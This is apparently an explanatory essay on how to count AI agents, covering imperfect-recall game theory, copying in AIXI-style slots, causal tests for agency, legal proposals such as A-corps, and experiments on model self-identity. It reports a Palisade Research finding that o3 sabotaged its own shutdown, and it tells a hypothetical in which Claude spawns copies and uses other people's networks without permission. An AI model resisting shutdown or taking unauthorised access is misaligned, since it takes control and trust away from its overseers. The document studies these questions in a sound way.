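Under imperfect recall these refinements no longer help. If the player forgets the first choice, choosing left both times is a full equilibrium of the agent form, because left is best at each decision for a player who believes the other decision is left. Tewolde and colleagues point out that such equilibria can be arbitrarily bad. Even if the payoff for choosing right both times is a million, the agents can still end up with 1.

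### Deviating once or every time

The agent form separates information sets, but not repeated visits to the same one. An agent that considers changing its action there has to decide whether the change applies to every visit or only to this one. Tewolde and colleagues define an equilibrium for each answer. In an EDT equilibrium, no player gains by changing what it does on every visit to an information set. In a CDT equilibrium, no player gains by changing it on a single visit. They judge both kinds of change by the payoff the player expects before the game starts, which they consider more suitable for AI agents and teams than the payoff expected from the present moment on.

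For the driver, the evidential test compares values of 4*p* − 3*p*² along the whole curve. The causal test uses only the slope of the curve at the current plan, 4 − 6*p*. The slope is zero at *p* = 2/3, which is why Aumann and colleagues' driver was indifferent.

The two tests give the same result for that driver but different results for one in an example from Tewolde and colleagues. This driver passes up to three identical exits, and gets 6 if he leaves at the third and 0 otherwise. Continuing with probability *p* at each exit is worth 6*p*²(1 − *p*) on average. The best *p* is again 2/3, which gives 0.89. Always exiting is worth 0, but it is a CDT equilibrium because a driver who continues once will leave at the next exit and still get nothing. It isn't an EDT equilibrium, because tossing a coin at every exit would be worth 0.75.

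Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. With several players, only a CDT equilibrium is certain to exist. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with a forgetful footballer taking a penalty. She chooses a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, while the goalkeeper picks a side to block. She misses if her two choices differ.

A goal is worth 1 to her and −1 to the goalkeeper, and any other outcome is worth 0 to both. If the goalkeeper favours one side, she should always choose the other, and then the goalkeeper should switch. If the goalkeeper is equally likely to go either way, she should pick one side and stick to it, which scores half the time. But then the goalkeeper should always block that side. So there is no Nash equilibrium, even though the game is finite. Nash's proof doesn't apply, because randomising separately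 at each decision makes her payoff depend on products of her own probabilities.

In one CDT equilibrium, every choice is an even coin toss and she scores a quarter of the time. She can't improve her score by changing one decision alone. If she could toss a single coin beforehand and remember the result, she would score half the time and the game would have a Nash equilibrium. A common seed would help two copies that have to act alike, although it was a drawback for copies that did best by acting differently.

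### How hard the equilibria are to find

With imperfect recall, a player's expected payoff is a polynomial in its probabilities, like 4*p* − 3*p*², but possibly with very many variables. Finding the highest point of such a function can be extremely difficult. Tewolde and colleagues work out how the difficulty depends on the kind of equilibrium, if the answer may contain a very small error:

| Equilibrium | One player | Several players |
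|---|---|---|
| Nash | Does any plan reach a given payoff? NP-complete | Does one exist? Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| EDT | Find one: PLS-complete, if the number of actions at each point is limited | Does one exist? Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| CDT | Find one: CLS-complete | Find one: PPAD-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Σ₂ᵖ contains NP and is probably larger. PPAD is the class for finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. PLS covers problems that a program can solve by making improvements until none is left, though this may take a very long time. CLS consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD.

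CDT equilibria are therefore easier to find than the other two kinds, on the usual assumption that these classes differ. To check one, a computer only has to try each available action once at each information set. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), by four of the same researchers, establishes the result for CDT with one player and notes that gradient methods can find such equilibria. These methods adjust a policy in small steps to raise the payoff, and stop where the slope gives no further improvement.

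Tewolde and colleagues ask whether agents with limited computing power should reason causally to save computation. However, the easiest equilibrium to find may have a much lower payoff than the best plan. The results also concern the hardest cases, and particular games can be easier. With three identical exits, a gradient method that starts at any *p* strictly between 0 and 1 climbs towards 2/3, and gets stuck at 0 only if it starts there.

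### Copying and deletion in slots

The forgetful player in these games has a fixed set of decision points and receives one payoff for all of them. The 2014 multi-slot framework instead lets the number of instances change. Each slot can hold an agent, and at every step the environment can copy agents into other slots or delete them.

The framework extends the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its value function adds up the rewards it expects in its own future. If the agent can be copied, "its own future" can be defined in several ways, each of which gives a different value function.

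Suppose an agent in slot 1 earns 5 per round. It can stay, or copy itself into slot 2, after which each instance earns 4. It can also move, in which case it copies itself into slot 2, the environment deletes the original, and the copy earns 7.

| What the agent counts as its future | Stay | Copy | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever happens in slot 1 | **5** | 4 | 0 |
| The average over its surviving copies | 5 | 4 | **7** |
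| The total over its surviving copies | 5 | **8** | 7 |

The last two are lineage objectives, like those in branching populations. The agent has the same program, information and options in every row, but each definition leads to a different choice. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one definition over the others.

The framework is general enough to include a universal environment that simulates all the others in parallel. But it covers only agents that don't interact, so two copies can't face a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Copies also stop acting alike as soon as they observe different things, because an AIXI-like agent's actions depend on its whole history.

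*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies how agents of this kind interact. Its agents predict their own behaviour as well as their environment, whereas standard theory treats an agent's policy as separate from the environment. Each agent can therefore reason about others that run similar algorithms. This leads to new solution concepts and to forms of cooperation unavailable to agents that take the others' actions as given.

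## Tests for where one agent ends and another begins

The models so far all start from units that the modeller has already chosen. With software, choosing the units is a problem in itself, because two running programs can be the same in some respects and different in others:

| Case | Same network weights | Same conversation | Same reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model learns to write code and, in separate conversations, to find faults in it | Yes | No | No |
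| Two instances each solve half of a problem and earn a reward for the joint answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| One model plays both sides of a board game in a single conversation, and each side wants to win | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models from two companies take turns in one conversation and earn rewards as a team | No | Yes | Yes |

Which shared feature matters depends on the question. If we want to know whether a reviewer will hide a programmer's faults, shared weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network) make it more likely that both have the same blind spots, a shared conversation makes it easier for them to coordinate, and a shared reward gives them a reason to.

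Copies that later come back together are harder still to count. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, considers AI systems very unlike humans, and one such case is a being that divides into a thousand copies and then recombines. Suppose it lives in a town with 999 other residents. While it is divided, the town shares out $1,000,000 equally and holds a vote. There are at least three possible rules:

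- **One share.** The copies count as one resident, so they get $1,000 and one vote between them.
- **A thousand shares.** Each copy counts, so the copies get about $500,250 and can outvote everyone else by 1,000 to 999. When they recombine, one being has all the money.
- **A share fixed before the division.** The town counts its residents on a set day, and anyone who divides later has to split what they already have. The being then gets one share, unless it arranges to be divided on the day of the count.

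Schwitzgebel holds that persons normally deserve equal treatment, including basic goods and the right to vote. He also rejects the argument that an AI system can't be a person if it can be duplicated. If a system splits into a thousand copies and each is a person, his view seems to support giving them a thousand shares, even if the copies later recombine and leave only one person to enjoy them.

### Changing the consequences

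*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

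The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30.

The model has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism, which is the rule that determines it from its causes. An experimenter can find the agent in four steps:

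1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is usually on the left, or if the mouse slips three times in four, it starts choosing left. Its choice therefore responds to both the cheese and the ice.
2. Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.
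3. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. It then stops responding to where the cheese is, which confirms that it was adapting because of what its choice could achieve.
4. Label the choice a decision and the cheese a payoff. Decisions and payoffs that are linked in this way belong to one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct game under certain assumptions. One is that agents always respond optimally to a change, so a mouse that never noticed the cheese had moved would not count as an agent. The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller left out the cheese, the mouse's position would appear to be its goal.

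Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma and each wants to maximize its own payoff. If the experimenter holds the second copy's rule fixed and changes the first copy's payoffs so that cooperating is better, the first copy starts to cooperate. It doesn't respond to changes in the second copy's payoffs, so the procedure finds two agents. If both copies want to maximize the total payoff, they both respond to changes in that total, and the procedure finds one agent.

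Kenton and colleagues consider this second result a mistake when the decision-makers really are separate. In their example, the procedure treats a robot and the human it helps as one agent because they have the same goal. They suggest that a condition about memory might tell such agents apart. But such a condition could also split a single forgetful player into two, such as the one who chooses left or right twice and can't remember the first choice.

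Copies that share one policy cause the same problem here as in Nash's equilibrium test, because nobody can hold one copy's rule fixed while the other adapts. If the modeller combines the two actions into one variable, the procedure can't find more than one agent, so the modeller has already decided the answer.

For a parent and a subagent, the answer depends on which of them adapts. Suppose a parent tells a subagent to search the first of two archives for a document, and the document then moves to the second. The experimenter holds the parent's instruction fixed and lets the subagent learn about the move. By this test, the subagent makes its own decision if it searches the second archive and is only a tool if it still searches the first. But if both want only to find the document, the procedure again counts them as one agent. They count as two if the subagent has a different goal, such as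 finishing quickly.

An obedient subagent can also be an agent if the model includes the parent's approval. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case in reinforcement learning, where an "actor" chooses whichever action a "critic" rates highest and the critic tries to predict the reward. The system contains two agents with different goals, because the actor responds to the ratings while the critic responds to the environment. A coarser model of the same system contains only one agent.

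Many trained systems would not count as agents, because their policies no longer change. Kenton and colleagues compare them to a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on unchanged, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent, and so is a frozen policy together with its training. However, a language model can sometimes adapt without retraining if someone tells it that the consequences of its actions have changed.

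Under this procedure, the number of agents in the town depends on what the copies want. There are a thousand if each copy cares only about what it can spend before they recombine on Friday, and one if they all care about what the recombined being will have. This number doesn't settle how many shares the town should give, because an agent in this sense need not be a person, and a thousand people could have a single goal.

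### Deciding whom to punish

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want to count agents so that the law can hold the right one responsible. In their opening story, a user asks Claude to improve a slow internet connection. Claude creates seventeen copies of itself and works with models from several other companies. The home network ends up using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

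Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification connects each action of an AI system to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identification divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that made the decision. They argue that the law needs both, because people can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. Employers can't prevent every crime by an employee either, which is one reason the law also punishes employees.

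In their example, nobody can tell the twins Anna and Betty apart. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter her. But if both are satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one and punish both.

Some numbers show how the right penalty depends on the twins' goals. Suppose each has $10,000, Betty can gain $5,000 by fraud, and the fine is $8,000 for each person the court punishes. The table gives the result in thousands of dollars:

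| What Betty wants to maximise | No fraud | Anna pays | Betty pays | Both pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own money | 10 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| The twins' total | 20 | 17 | 17 | 9 |
| The richer twin's money | 10 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

If Betty wants more money for herself, the court has to find the right twin or fine both. If she wants a larger total, fining either twin is enough, so the court doesn't need to tell them apart. If she cares only about the richer twin, fining that twin alone only cancels the gain, and the fraud is still worth trying if that twin might escape the fine. Software copies could have any of these goals. The agent that sent several copies of a message and counted only the best result resembled the last case.

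To find the units, Arbel and colleagues propose looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires that together produce actions. The idea comes from psychological theories of personal identity, but they don't require consciousness. It is enough that a group of programs behaves as if it were pursuing a consistent set of goals. They list six difficulties:

- A swarm of copies may contain one bundle or many.
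- Models from different companies can work together so closely that the boundaries between them stop mattering.
- An agent's weights, instructions and memories can change gradually until nothing of the original is left.
- Some instances exist for only a few seconds, and others for years.
- A copy may include only the weights, or also the instructions and the conversation so far, and it may be unclear which instance is the original.
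- Goals are hard to observe, and instances with different goals may behave alike.

One proposed solution is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its first AI manager would receive a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to others. For instance, one copy might be allowed to look at network settings and another to spend up to $100. The law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried a valid digital signature.

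An action signed by an A-corp legally counts as the action of one legal person, however many programs were involved, and the public register shows which humans own the A-corp. This solves one counting problem and provides thin identification for signed actions. If a program acts without a signature, as the ones in the story might, investigators still have to find out who was behind it.

Thick identification is supposed to follow from incentives. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so a manager should share full control only with systems that have the same goals. A manager can trust an exact copy of itself if it wants users to get help, no matter who provides it, but not if it wants to provide the help *itself*, because the copy would want to use the resources for its own efforts. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that share control with systems that have different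 goals to waste their resources and disappear, leaving those that act coherently.

This prediction could fail in at least two ways. An A-corp can survive for a long time with managers who disagree, as ordinary companies often do. A group with one goal can also run several A-corps, which brings back the problem of the twins. Suppose a group has $100 million and is considering a project that is equally likely to earn $15 million or to cause $100 million of damage. If all the money is in one A-corp, the group loses $42.5 million on average by taking the project. If the group divides the money equally among ten A-corps and runs the project through one of them, it can lose only that A-corp's $10 million, so it gains $2.5 million on average.

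Arbel and colleagues expect registration and funding costs to discourage such splitting. They also want courts to be quick to hold owners personally liable when an A-corp has too little money for the risks it takes. These measures would help, but a court would still have to find out that the ten A-corps belong together before it could treat them as one.

For the dividing being, an A-corp works like a share fixed before the division. A new copy has no money of its own, so if the A-corp has $1,000, the manager can let each of the thousand copies spend $1. The copies can't get more from the town by multiplying, unless they register new A-corps and the town counts those. The arrangement covers property but not votes, and the money ultimately belongs to the A-corp's human owners. That ownership would be hard to justify if the being is a person, a question Arbel and colleagues deliberately set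 aside.

### Asking the models

Another approach is to see where AI systems draw the boundary themselves. A language model might identify with its weights, one conversation, the character it plays, or a whole family of models. Replacement by a newer version may look like death to a model that identifies with its weights, but more like growing up to one that identifies with the model family.

The choice also matters for strategy. Suppose a user is trying to talk a model into revealing a secret and can restart the conversation after every refusal. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88 per cent. A model that thinks of itself as the policy behind all the conversations therefore has more reason to be cautious than one that thinks of itself as a single conversation.

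*The Artificial Self* (2026) reports that telling a model to adopt a different boundary can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. In one experiment, models rated possible switches from one identity to another, to test how stable these identities are. A follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, used system prompts (instructions a model receives before a conversation) to give models self-contradictory identities. Models could still prefer these identities when offered coherent ones. The effect was weaker but still present in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A stable preference is therefore poor evidence that a model has found a natural boundary.

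Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research that measured actions instead of ratings. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, every model that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. But the message also made the shutdown sound more final, which could also explain the increase. A better test would be to tell some models that another copy was running elsewhere and tell others that an unrelated model was.

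None of these experiments shows how a model treats its copies when its interests conflict with theirs. A model loses nothing by giving a rating, and one that acts out an identity from its prompt may just be following instructions. In the shutdown experiment, no other copy had anything to gain or lose.

A more direct test would let an instance choose between 5 points for itself and 3 points each for itself and another instance of the same model. If it regards the other instance as part of itself, it should prefer the total of 6. Researchers would need to repeat the test with a different model as the partner, because an instance that shares with that model too may simply be generous. They would also need to ensure that the points matter to the model, for example by using them as rewards in training.

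Even a good test of this kind could stop working once the agents had a stake in the answer. If the town gave a share to every copy that considered itself separate, the being would gain about $499,000 if its copies said they were separate, whatever they believed.
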